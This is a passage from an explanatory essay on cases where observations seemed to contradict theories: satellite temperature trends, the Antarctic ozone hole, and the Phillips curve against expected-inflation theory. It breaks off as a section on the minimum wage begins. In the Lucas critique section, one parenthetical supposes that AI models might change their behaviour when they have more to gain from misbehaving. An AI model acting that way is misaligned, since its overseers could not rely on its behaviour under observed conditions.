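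Mears and Wentz showed how this goes wrong. If the ground and all the air warm by 1 °C an hour, the side of the scan that is about 20 minutes earlier should come out 0.33 °C cooler than the centre. But the formula subtracts that side's outermost views three times, and those are the earliest and therefore the coolest, so the result comes out 0.61 °C warmer instead. This is probably why Spencer and Christy's correction for NOAA-11 had the wrong sign in the tropics.

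The table gives the trends in °C per decade.

| Problem | Layer and period | Spencer and Christy's trend | After correction or reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling orbits (1998) | Lower troposphere, global, 1979–1995 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Calibration, mainly of NOAA-9 (2003) | Middle troposphere, global, 1979–2001 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Hour of measurement (2005) | Lower troposphere, tropics, 1979–2003 | −0.015 | 0.051 in their own revision; 0.153 in Mears and Wentz's analysis |

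Spencer and Christy accepted the 2005 correction and updated their record. The old record's agreement with weather balloons then looked like a coincidence. Gavin suggests that the balloon stations in the comparison may have been mostly at high latitudes, where the satellite error was small. SCNAT's *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved* reports that sunlight had heated the instruments on daytime balloons, and that the balloon record acquired a false cooling trend as people became better at correcting for this. The balloon and satellite data were separate, but both had errors that hid warming.

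Santer and colleagues found a better way to judge the conflict, which was to compare monthly changes with trends over decades. From month to month, tropical air warmed and cooled more than the surface did, and the ratio was about the same in theory, models and observations. Only over decades did most of the observations disagree with the models. So either the physics is different over decades, or the records contain long-term errors. They thought errors were more plausible, because small mistakes in joining records from different satellites barely affect monthly swings but can change a long trend a lot. In 2000, Wentz and Schabel had already noticed the agreement over short periods, so this clue existed before anyone found the mistake in the time correction.

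The size of the uncertainty was another clue. Santer and colleagues give tropical surface warming of 0.12 to 0.14 °C per decade, and multiplying by 1.3 gives an expected 0.16 to 0.18 °C per decade in the lower troposphere. The three tropical trends in the last row of the table, all from the same satellites, differ by up to 0.17 °C per decade. When analysts' choices can change a result by nearly the whole predicted effect, the result isn't strong evidence for or against the prediction.

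If people look for errors only in data that contradict their theory, the corrected data will drift towards the theory whether or not it is true. The satellite corrections deserve more trust than this suggests, because evidence other than the models' predictions supported them. The satellites' orbits were falling, and Spencer and Christy checked the 2005 error and agreed that it was a mistake. They also had good reason to look for errors that exaggerated the warming, and correcting some of the errors they found did reduce it. The choice of a factor for NOAA-9 is less reassuring, because it involved more judgement.

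### The gap that remains

Arrhenius made mistakes too, and his mechanism was a much better guide to the direction of the change than to its size. His estimate of 6 °C was too high. Archer and Pierrehumbert give 2.5 to 4 °C as the modern estimate and think he was lucky to get so close. Langley's data did not extend to the wavelengths around 15 microns, where carbon dioxide matters most, and the resulting errors about absorption raised his estimate, while treating the atmosphere as one layer lowered it.

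Most of the present dispute about the satellites is also about the size of the warming. The research programme that once reported cooling now gives a global warming trend of 0.16 °C per decade since 1979 (Spencer 2026, *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for May, 2026*). But models still tend to predict too much warming high above the tropics. In *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming*, Po-Chedley, Santer and colleagues (2021) say that the average model warms the middle troposphere there about twice as fast as the satellites show. In *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, Spencer (2026) found that all 39 models he compared showed more warming than each of the averages from satellites, balloons and reanalyses (which combine many kinds of weather data). McKitrick and Christy, in *Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric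 Layers*, found that 38 recent models showed too much warming globally as well.

Spencer thinks the models exaggerate how much water vapour amplifies warming, which would mean they also predict too much future warming. Po-Chedley and colleagues attribute part of the gap to natural variability, whose effect could shrink or reverse in later decades. *Discovering the causes for model-observation discrepancy in tropical tropospheric warming trends* also reports that most models overestimate the trend, but that they reproduce fairly well the year-to-year link between the temperatures of the tropical sea and the air above it. This suggests that some of the error comes from how the models warm the sea surface rather than from how they move heat upwards.

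Some of the gap also comes from including models that warm too fast everywhere. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, shows results for all the newest models and for only those whose response to carbon dioxide fits other evidence. The predictions from the second group match observations well at the sea surface.

The same page has a longer test, which uses forecasts that the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. The surface has warmed by 0.23 °C per decade since 1984. The forecast was 0.29 in their middle scenario and ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 across all three. The middle forecast was about a quarter too high, but much closer than a forecast of no warming would have been.

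The gap has also become part of a political argument. In July 2025, as the administration was proposing to overturn the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, by Christy, Curry, Spencer, McKitrick and a fifth author. Climate scientists consulted for Science Feedback's *Misleading U.S. Department of Energy climate report chooses bias over science* thought the report was biased. In announcing it, the Department of Energy (2025) said that warming from carbon dioxide "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed". The department was disputing how harmful the warming is, while accepting the effect that Ångström thought he had ruled out.

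## The ozone hole, which theory had not predicted

Chemists had identified the gases that threatened the ozone layer eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, but they expected a small, slow loss. The surprising ozone measurements were right, unlike the measurements that had seemed to contradict the theory of greenhouse warming, which were misleading.

### Chlorine from spray cans

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. A 5% loss of ozone lets about 10% more ultraviolet reach the ground, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

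Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, partly because they hardly react with anything. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what eventually happens to them. The amount in the air roughly matched everything that industry had ever produced, so nothing in the lower atmosphere seemed to be removing them. Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

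$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps. It first takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). A free oxygen atom then releases the chlorine, which can attack another ozone molecule. Because chlorine is a catalyst, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The chlorine stops destroying ozone when it forms an inactive compound, such as hydrogen chloride, and starts again if another reaction breaks up that compound. Ozone loss therefore depends heavily on how much of the chlorine is in inactive compounds.

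Molina and Rowland expected all this to happen slowly. CFC molecules would last 40 to 150 years, and at the emission rates of the time their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its existing level. Even if people cut emissions when they first noticed damage, it would probably keep getting worse for some time. Molina and Rowland gave no percentage for the ozone loss, but they calculated that CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as the number of nitric oxide molecules released by a fleet of high-flying aircraft that others had estimated would destroy 6% of the ozone. They also acknowledged that they had considered only reactions between gases. Scientists knew almost nothing about chlorine reactions on particles in the stratosphere.

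Later models predicted the largest percentage loss at a height of about 40 km, where there is little ozone. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists therefore expected the total ozone overhead to fall by only about 1% per decade, and did not expect to detect such a small change for a decade or longer.

### The estimates rise and fall

Official bodies repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at roughly the same rate. The first two figures in the table are from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). The others are from *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* (Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues), a chapter of the 1985 international assessment.

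| Year | Assessment | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US National Research Council | 7.5% |
| 1979 | US National Research Council | 16.5% |
| 1981 | World Meteorological Organization | 5–9% |
| 1984 | US National Research Council | 2–4% |
| 1985 | International assessment | 5–9% |

The changes came mostly from better laboratory measurements of reaction rates and from reactions that earlier models had left out. Other gases also affected the predictions. When modellers added more methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide to one scenario with a large increase in chlorine, their results ranged from a 5.2% loss of ozone to a 0.2% gain.

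The lower estimates probably made the problem seem less urgent. The headline of Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) announced that the estimates had halved. Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator on CFCs, recalls in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that the models' predictions changed each time scientists refined them and were sometimes contradictory. During the treaty negotiations, he says, the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at the existing level of emissions. Thirty years of measurements had also shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes. This was weak evidence against the theory, since its supporters didn't expect a detectable loss yet.

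The estimated ozone loss fell by at least three quarters from 1979 to 1984, but it had more than doubled in the three years before that, so it wasn't obviously settling down. In about 1979, the British government said that such estimates were of doubtful significance. That was probably a better reading than taking the later fall as a sign that the danger was shrinking. In one exercise that Johnston and colleagues describe, two scientists ran a model 329 times, varying the reaction rates and other inputs within their known uncertainties. The average loss was 6.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. This range allowed only for errors in the reactions that the model included.

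In a similar exercise, another group discarded two pairs of model runs that predicted extremely large changes in ozone. This was reasonable, because those runs also contained much less reactive nitrogen than anyone had measured. But a shortage of reactive nitrogen later proved to be one of the conditions that made the ozone hole possible.

### One instrument at Halley Bay

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s, though looking for long-term changes was not their original purpose, according to Shanklin's *Reflections on the ozone hole*. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground-based instrument that compares the strength of sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs some of these wavelengths more than others, so the comparison shows how much ozone is overhead. The result is in Dobson units, each equal to a 0.01 mm layer of pure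 ozone at ordinary surface pressure and temperature. A normal October reading at Halley was about 300 units, or 3 mm.

Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist at the British Antarctic Survey, was working through a backlog of these readings. He had heard that spray cans and Concorde might damage the ozone layer and thought it unlikely. In UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he recalls planning to show the public that recent values were the same as those from a decade earlier, but the recent values were lower. His boss thought it might be a single odd year, but the rest of the backlog showed that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s. In *Back to the future*, Shanklin describes taking a new Dobson instrument to Halley to compare with the old one.

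Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the results in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. By 1984, the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two thirds of its earlier thickness. (Benedick gives a loss of 40%, perhaps because he is comparing the lowest readings in mid-October.) The British Antarctic Survey puts the fall in the October average at around 3% a year from 1976, about 30 times the global rate scientists had expected. A spring loss over one station is not directly comparable to a worldwide average, but the models had not predicted anything like this loss.

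Farman and colleagues blamed part of this failure on how people had used the models. The standard models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° north, and people often accepted their results by default as global estimates. A few newer models varied with latitude, and some predicted larger losses towards the poles. An appendix to a 1982 National Academies report had also criticized research for focusing too narrowly on total ozone and paying too little attention to how ozone's distribution by height and latitude might change.

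### What the satellite team saw

NASA's software flagged low satellite ozone readings as possible errors but kept them, according to a letter by Richard McPeters, who led NASA's ozone processing team. The letter was published in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The software flagged any value below 180 units because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. In a popular version of the story, the software threw the low readings away, and NASA would otherwise have found the hole first. Benedick repeated this version to the Senate, and RealClimate (2017) calls it "mostly true, but not quite".

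In mid-1984, while processing data from October 1983, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags. The satellite was well past its design life, so the team first suspected a fault and then looked for a ground station to check against. Halley did not send its readings to the international archive, but the South Pole station did, and it had reported a normal 300 units. Nobody knew yet that the operators there had measured at the wrong wavelengths, so the satellite team became cautious about its own correct data. In late 1984, after further checks, it submitted a summary of the low readings for a conference the following August, but Farman and colleagues published first.

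McPeters writes that the myth began when a colleague who had not worked on the processing gave a wrong answer in a television interview. But it is partly true that past experience built into the software hindered the measurements. Bhartia and McPeters explain that the software calculated total ozone by comparing each reading with 21 standard profiles, which ranged from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it was least reliable where the atmosphere had changed most.

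There was another missed chance in October 1983, when Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of around 200 units. The centre did not run the satellite instruments, and the team that did was about nine months behind with its data. In any case, the surprise was the decline over many years, which Halley had a long enough record to show. A single low reading was not very surprising, because satellites had occasionally recorded such values over Antarctica since 1970.

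### Chemistry on cloud particles

Farman and colleagues correctly suggested that chlorine and extreme cold were responsible, but they did not have the full mechanism. Most chlorine in the lower stratosphere is in two inactive compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. Johnston and colleagues' 1985 chapter mentions a reaction between them that releases chlorine. The reaction is very slow when both are gases but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. The panel thought it might also happen on droplets in the stratosphere, but had too little evidence to include it in the models.

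Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986), proposed that this reaction was taking place on the particles of polar clouds. (Rowland was one of them, and two others had sat on the 1985 panel.) During the Antarctic winter, strong winds isolate the air over the pole, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, the two inactive compounds react:

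$$\text{HCl} + \text{ClONO}_2 \rightarrow \text{Cl}_2 + \text{HNO}_3$$

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, and the nitric acid (HNO₃) tends to stay in the particles. This removes the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise make the chlorine inactive again. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which start to destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland's second step is slow at this height because there are few free oxygen atoms. Instead, chlorine monoxide reacts with itself or with a similar bromine compound, which also frees the chlorine.

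There were other explanations. Bowman (1986) argued that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere had contributed to the decline by moving ozone around, rather than chlorine destroying it. Another theory attributed the decline to nitrogen oxides that solar activity had produced high in the atmosphere. The solar theory required large amounts of nitrogen oxides, whereas the cloud theory required very little of them and a great deal of chlorine monoxide. The circulation theory gave no reason to expect extra chlorine monoxide. Measuring these gases would therefore help distinguish between the theories, which another year of ozone readings could not do.

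Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986, and in August and September 1987 scientists flew instruments into the hole on a DC-8 and a converted U-2 spy plane. The U-2's instruments detected abundant chlorine monoxide inside the cold polar air. By mid-September, ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. The National Academies report that by 1987 Antarctic ozone was more than 50% below its 1979 level, and that the loss reached 95% between 15 and 20 km up. In one of the 1985 models, ozone at 20 km rose by 3.9% with about five times as much chlorine as the air then contained.

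### The theory's mistake

The Halley record deserved a lot of weight even though it came from one station, because the ozone loss was much larger than any likely instrument error and a second instrument was available to check the first. Satellites then showed that the loss extended across Antarctica. By contrast, the errors in the early satellite temperature records were about as large as the warming they were supposed to detect.

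The record was strong evidence against the models' predictions of the size, speed and location of ozone loss. But it mildly supported the idea that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, since CFCs had increased as ozone fell. Farman and colleagues made the match look striking by plotting CFC concentrations upside down on the same graph. Many other things had also increased since the 1970s, however, and scientists needed the chemistry and the flights to show that chlorine was the cause.

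Before 1985, a careful observer could reasonably have concluded that the models' error bars were too narrow, but not that the true loss would be larger than predicted. Molina and Rowland had pointed out the gap in 1974, and the 1985 panel named the crucial reaction. But the panel gave similar prominence to reactions involving sodium from meteors, which proved unimportant to the hole. Some reactions that chemists had added earlier had also lowered the estimates of ozone loss.

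The ozone hole shows at least that a few observations can reveal that a theory understates a risk, and that a theory can be right about a cause but badly wrong about the numbers. Benedick draws a stronger lesson. He says that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled, from 0.6 to over 2 parts per billion, with no effect on ozone until it crossed an unexpected threshold. If so, no one could have predicted the later loss from the reassuring measurements of earlier years. The threshold may have been less abrupt, because Solomon and colleagues describe a smooth decline in ozone from about 1975, and natural variation could have hidden smaller losses before then.

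### A treaty before the proof

Governments began negotiating limits on CFCs in late 1986 and signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while the research planes were still flying. Scientists announced the first results from the flights about two weeks later. In March 1988, an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs and related gases had caused the losses there and over Antarctica.

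So governments did not act on proof from the hole. Benedick says most scientists regarded it as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Bhartia and McPeters think the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, but did a great deal to make the public and politicians accept the phase-out. Its indirect influence is hard to judge, because newspapers had been printing satellite images of it since November 1985.

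The theory was enough to justify a treaty, but the models were a poor guide to how strict it should be. By 1988, chlorine in the stratosphere had reached about 3 parts per billion. New studies indicated that holding it there would make the Antarctic hole permanent, and that chlorine would have to return to 2 parts per billion or less for the hole to close. Governments then agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and later extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

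## The Phillips curve against the theory of expected inflation

The theory of expected inflation was unusually hard to test because the behavior of workers and employers, unlike that of carbon dioxide or chlorine, depends on what people expect. Around 1970, several leading economists checked the theory against about twenty years of American data and concluded that it was wrong. By the end of the decade most of their colleagues had accepted the theory, partly because of an argument that the tests could have given the same results even if it was true.

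### A curve from British wages

When few people are out of work, employers have to outbid each other for staff, so wages should rise faster. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change*, looked for this pattern in British records from 1861 to 1957. He fitted a curve to the years up to 1913:

$$w = 9.638\,U^{-1.394} - 0.900$$

Here $w$ is the yearly percentage rise in wages and $U$ is the percentage of workers without a job. On the curve, wages grow about 2.8% a year when unemployment is 2% and do not grow when it is about 5.5%.

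Phillips then compared later years with the old curve. In *The History of the Phillips Curve*, Robert J. Gordon calls the match remarkably close except in 1951 and 1952, after a devaluation had made imports more expensive. Gordon took part in the later dispute over the curve, so his histories are also a participant's account. His description of the match seems generous to the years after the First World War. Wages fell by 22.2% in 1921, when the curve alone implied a fall of less than 1%. Phillips attributed part of the difference to a sudden jump in unemployment.

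Firms can pay higher wages without raising prices if each worker produces more. After allowing for this, Phillips estimated that prices would be stable at roughly 2.5% unemployment.

In 1960, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow looked for a similar curve in American data. The pattern did not hold for the 1930s or the two world wars, and the unemployment rate that went with stable prices had risen from about 3% before the Second World War to 5% or 6% in the 1950s. Still, if such a curve stays in place for long enough, a government can accept slightly higher inflation in return for lower unemployment. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation* (2024) says that people generally believed in this permanent trade-off in the 1960s, and that the belief was a critical error.

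### Why the gain in jobs should disappear

The economists Edmund Phelps, in 1967, and Milton Friedman, in a lecture published in 1968, argued that the trade-off would last only until people expected the inflation. Suppose a government spends more to reduce unemployment, and firms raise both wages and prices. As Econlib explains, workers at first notice the higher wages but not how much prices have risen, so more of them take jobs. Later they expect the higher inflation and insist on wages that keep up with it. Unemployment returns to its old level, but inflation stays high.

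In symbols, the theory is

$$\pi_t = \pi^e_t - b\,(U_t - U^*)$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation this year, $\pi^e_t$ is the inflation people expected and $b$ is a positive constant. $U^*$ is the natural rate of unemployment, the only rate at which inflation turns out as people expected.

Friedman wrote, "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." Suppose the natural rate is 5%, $b$ is 0.5 and a government holds unemployment at 3%. Inflation will then be one percentage point higher than people expect. If inflation starts at zero and people expect each year's rate to equal the previous year's, it will be 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 10% in the tenth.

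American inflation was already behaving this way. It rose from less than 2% in 1963 to 5.5% in 1970, and from 1966 unemployment was below 4%. According to Gordon (2018), in *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve*, Samuelson and Solow would have predicted a steady 3% inflation at that level of unemployment. Gordon also suspects that colleagues at the University of Chicago influenced Friedman. Several of them had advised governments in Latin America, where inflation was high and obviously had little connection with unemployment.

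### The tests that went against the theory

If the theory is right, an extra percentage point of expected inflation adds a full point to actual inflation. Economists tested this by putting a coefficient $a$ in front of expected inflation and estimating it:

$$\pi_t = a\,\pi^e_t - b\,(U_t - U^*)$$

The theory requires $a = 1$. If $a$ is smaller, each round of wage and price rises adds less to inflation than the one before. With $a = 0.4$, inflation in the example rises from 1% to 1.4% to 1.56% and eventually settles at about 1.7%, and the government can keep unemployment at 3% permanently.

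Economists had no good record of the inflation workers expected, so they estimated it with a weighted average of past inflation rates, using weights that added up to 1. Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* describes how Solow and James Tobin justified making the weights add up to 1. They imagined that inflation had always been zero, then rose to 1% and stayed there. People would eventually expect 1%, and a weighted average of past rates gives that answer only if the weights add up to 1.

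Solow estimated $a$ at 0.4. Gordon (1970), in *The Recent Acceleration of Inflation and Its Lessons for the Future*, got 0.45 from data for 1951 to 1969. He wrote that his equations refuted the theory, and they reproduced the course of inflation from 1964 to 1969 quite accurately. Solow, who had supervised Gordon's doctorate, said the theory "gets essentially no support from the data" and suggested leaving it out of the discussion unless somebody had something new to offer.

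The equations did worse in 1970, when the American economy slowed sharply and inflation rose despite rising unemployment. By the last quarter, Gordon's earlier equations were predicting price rises about two percentage points too low. Gordon (1971) revised them in *Inflation in Recession and Recovery* and still concluded that the data did not support the theory. His new estimate of $a$ was 0.6, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.9. Fellner (1971) leaned towards Friedman's side in *Phillips-Type Approach or Acceleration?* but called Gordon's work an important contribution.

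Gordon had reasonable explanations for the surprise. For example, a larger share of the unemployed were now young people and women, so the official unemployment rate understated how scarce experienced men were. But by then forecasters had underestimated inflation for several years in a row, which should have made them less confident in the estimates.

### How a true theory could fail the test

Thomas Sargent published a reply in 1971. It turns on how much of one year's inflation carries over to the next.

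Suppose the theory is true, so $a = 1$. Suppose too that inflation tends to die away, and that on average only 40% of one year's rate carries over. People who have noticed this will expect 40% of last year's rate:

$$\pi^e_t = 0.4\,\pi_{t-1}$$

Putting this into the theory's equation gives

$$\pi_t = 0.4\,\pi_{t-1} - b\,(U_t - U^*)$$

Expectations have their full effect here, and people correctly expect less inflation than there was last year. An economist who assumes that they expect last year's rate to continue will estimate a coefficient of 0.4 and wrongly conclude that the theory is false.

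More generally, the economist is estimating $a \times v$, where $v$ is the share of last year's inflation that people expect to continue. An estimate of 0.4 could mean that $a$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.4, or that $a$ is 0.4 and $v$ is 1. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so the estimate gives no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose that policy changes and 90% of each year's inflation carries over. The theory is the same and people are just as rational, but the estimated coefficient rises to 0.9. After a year of 5% inflation, people now expect 4.5% instead of 2%. A forecast that still uses the old coefficient will be 2.5 percentage points too low. Forecasters in the late 1960s also predicted too little inflation.

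(Sargent's own numerical example has a carry-over of 30% and treats unemployment as the thing to be explained, but the reasoning is the same.)

Hall and Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, point out that the early researchers could have used a separate equation to measure how much of one year's inflation carried over to the next. Gordon's 1970 paper included a table of consumer price inflation for 1951 to 1969. Regressing each year's rate on the previous year's gives a carry-over of about 0.46, almost the same as his estimate of 0.45 for $a$. The match is partly luck, since there are only 18 pairs of years and his equation had other variables. Still, if the theory of expected inflation were true, his equation would have produced a coefficient of roughly 0.45.

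Sargent's argument removes an objection to the theory but gives no new reason to believe it. It also assumes that people have worked out how persistent inflation is. In a related dispute about interest rates, Summers argued in *Estimating the Long-Run Relationship between Interest Rates and Inflation* (1984) that the standard criticism of such tests is not justified once economists account for how people learn.

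### How the estimates moved

If Sargent was right, the coefficient should be higher in periods when inflation is more persistent. Gordon later extended his data back to 1892 and found this pattern. Inflation was not very persistent during much of American history before 1950.

| Estimate | Data | Coefficient on past inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Solow, 1969 | About 20 years | 0.4 |
| Gordon, 1970 | 1951–1969 | 0.45 |
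| Gordon, 1971 | Early 1950s onwards | 0.6 |
| Gordon's later work | 1892–1929 | 0.40 |
| Gordon's later work | 1929–1953 | 0.60 |
| Gordon's later work | 1954–1980 | 1.06 |

The rise is better evidence than any single estimate, because a permanent trade-off with a fixed coefficient gives no reason to expect it.

But in 1972 Gordon proposed a rival explanation, in which expected inflation has only a partial effect on wages when it is low and a full effect when it is above about 7%. This also explains why the coefficient rose as inflation did, and it fits the 1930s. Unemployment was above 8.5% for twelve years, and the simple theory implies that prices should have fallen faster and faster, but they did not.

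*Robert J. Gordon and the introduction of the natural rate hypothesis* (Goutsmedt and Rubin, 2018) found nothing in Gordon's writings to explain why he dropped this model. In his own history, Gordon wrote that estimates of the coefficient had reached 1 by 1972 and that Sargent's argument settled the question. Goutsmedt and Rubin call that account oversimplified. By 1975 Gordon was assuming a coefficient of 1 without testing it, and he first reported an estimate close to 1 in 1977, after revisions to the official data. So at least one prominent opponent accepted the theory before his own tests supported it.

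### The Lucas critique

In 1976, Robert Lucas generalized the problem with these tests into a warning now called the Lucas critique. People's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. An equation that economists estimate under one policy therefore reflects people's expectations under that policy, and its coefficients may change when the policy does. Even an equation that has forecast well for years can be a bad guide to the effects of a new policy.

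Suppose a government sees the estimate of 0.4 and decides to hold unemployment at 3% permanently. Inflation then persists, people learn to expect it, and the coefficient rises towards 1, so the government's attempt to use the trade-off makes it disappear.

Hall and Sargent illustrate this with American football, where a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. Teams often kick the ball away on the fourth down and almost never on the third. If the rules allowed only three downs, a sensible fan would expect kicks on the third, even though the records contain hardly any. (AI models might similarly change their behaviour if they had more to gain from misbehaving.)

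Sargent showed that for any economy under a single policy regime, there are two models that fit the data equally well, one in which predictable policy affects output and one in which only surprises do. More data from the same regime can't tell them apart, so economists need data from before and after a change of policy, or from countries with different policies.

Sargent and Salih Neftci tried the first approach. They found that American monetary policy had changed in 1965, and then tested whether each kind of model held both before and after the change. They clearly rejected the model in which predictable policy matters (p = 0.002) and narrowly failed to reject the one in which only surprises matter (p = 0.062, against a threshold of 0.05). Lucas compared countries and found that high inflation did not go with low unemployment. Sargent considered both results tentative, and wrote that the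 overall evidence against either the theory or its rivals was "not spectacular."

### Oil prices and the 1970s

In 1974 and 1975, the United States had a sharp rise in inflation and a deep recession at the same time. In 1978, Lucas and Sargent wrote of the "wreckage" of Keynesian economics, the school Solow and Tobin belonged to. Many people remember the decade as proof that Friedman was right.

Gordon thinks that supply shocks, such as the jump in oil prices, caused much of what happened. People can't easily use less oil when it becomes more expensive, so they spend more on it and have less to spend on other things. Other prices and wages are slow to fall, so firms sell less and lay off workers. Inflation and unemployment then rise together, whether or not anyone's expectations have changed. Energy's share of American spending tripled between 1972 and 1981. *The Variance and Acceleration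 of Inflation in the 1970s* (Frye and Gordon, 1980) lists several causes of the second surge in inflation, from 1976 to 1980: another oil shock, rapid growth in demand, a weaker dollar, slower productivity growth and higher payroll taxes.

Economists can measure oil and import prices independently of the inflation they are trying to explain, so supply shocks need not become an excuse for any failed forecast. Gordon found that an equation with supply shocks, the natural rate and past inflation worked well from the 1960s to the 1990s.

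The mid-1970s are weaker evidence for Friedman than they look, since an oil shock could have produced high inflation and high unemployment together even if his theory were wrong. The rise in inflation in the late 1960s is better evidence, because it came before the oil shocks and continued after Phelps and Friedman had published their reasons for expecting it.

### Was anyone fooled by the curve?

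James Forder, a historian of economics at Oxford, argues that the usual story about naive policymakers is a myth. In *Nine views of the Phillips curve* (Forder, 2019), he writes that economists were familiar with the link between wages and unemployment long before 1958, and with the argument about expectations before 1968. He says Samuelson and Solow did not recommend inflation, and that almost nobody in the 1960s thought inflation could reduce unemployment for long. He thinks some of the confusion arose because economists used "Phillips curve" for at least eight different things. Forder makes the full case in *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2014), where he finds almost no sign that the trade-off led to inflationary policy.

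In a review of the book, Mazumder (2015) finds Forder persuasive about Phillips, Samuelson and Solow but thinks he goes too far in his claims about policy. A central banker who privately favoured some inflation would be unlikely to say so in public, so a lack of such statements proves little.

Documents from around 1970 give each side some support. In January 1970, the economist Henry Wallich said that a "school of thought" had advocated inflation to raise employment, which suggests that the story isn't purely a later invention. Gordon himself argued in 1971 for holding unemployment at about 4% and accepting inflation of about 5%. But he was arguing against the Nixon administration, which planned to let unemployment rise for a while to bring inflation down.

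Forder's challenge is about who believed in the trade-off and whether it influenced policy. It does not affect the coefficients or Sargent's explanation of them. If anything, it makes the early tests look more harmful, because they gave economists a reason to doubt an argument about expectations that, in Forder's view, they had previously taken for granted. Forder thinks the main effect of Phelps and Friedman's work, if it had one, was to raise that doubt.

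### What has lasted

Friedman's main claim was that central banks can move unemployment away from its natural rate for a while but can't keep it there. Hall and Sargent think this claim has held up well across many countries and decades. Economists now argue mostly about what the natural rate is and how inflation behaves in the short run.

Friedman's explanation of the short run has held up much worse. He supposed that workers take more jobs in a boom because they don't notice that prices are rising. Gordon objects that governments publish price indexes every month and workers see prices when they shop, so such mistakes could not last through a recession or boom of several years. Lucas's version, in which only surprises affect output, had the same weakness, and Lucas himself later said, "Monetary shocks just aren't that important." Gordon instead explains the short run by contracts and slow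 price-setting, which keep wages and prices from adjusting quickly. He accepted the natural rate but not Friedman's view that governments should stop trying to steer the economy.

The short-run curve has also become flatter. Inflation hardly responded to high unemployment from 2009 to 2013 or to low unemployment from 2016 to 2018, and it now depends less on past inflation. In 2016 the economist Olivier Blanchard suggested that the United States might have returned to a trade-off like that of the 1960s. Sargent's argument is a reason to be careful about this suggestion. People now seem to expect inflation of about 2%, the Federal Reserve's target, whatever inflation was the year before. As long as they do, the coefficient on past inflation will be low even if the theory is true.

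## The minimum wage in New Jersey against the competitive model

Friedman and Phelps's theory proved more reliable than the early data on inflation. About two decades later, a telephone survey of 410 fast-food restaurants contradicted the older and more widely taught prediction that minimum wages reduce employment. Later studies have mostly supported the survey's finding for moderate minimum wages, but economists still disagree about the effects of high ones.

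### Why a wage floor should cost jobs

In a competitive labour market, an employer can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, but nobody for less. It hires someone only if that person brings in at least as much as they cost. Suppose the going wage is $10 an hour, and each extra worker brings a restaurant a dollar less per hour than the one before. The 28th brings in $12, the 29th $11 and the 30th $10, so the restaurant employs 30 people. If the government sets a minimum wage of $12, the last two cost more than they bring in, and the restaurant keeps only 28. The model also predicts higher prices, because every restaurant's costs go up.

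*Minimum Wages and Employment* (Card and Krueger, 1994) calls the prediction that a higher minimum wage reduces employment "unambiguous", but the evidence for it was mixed. Studies of teenage employment in the 1970s usually supported it, and surveys of that work concluded that raising the minimum wage by 10% reduced teenage employment by 1% to 3%. A 1991 update found a much smaller effect. Other economists compared businesses that had to raise pay with businesses that didn't, and as early as 1960 they often found no loss of jobs.

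### The survey

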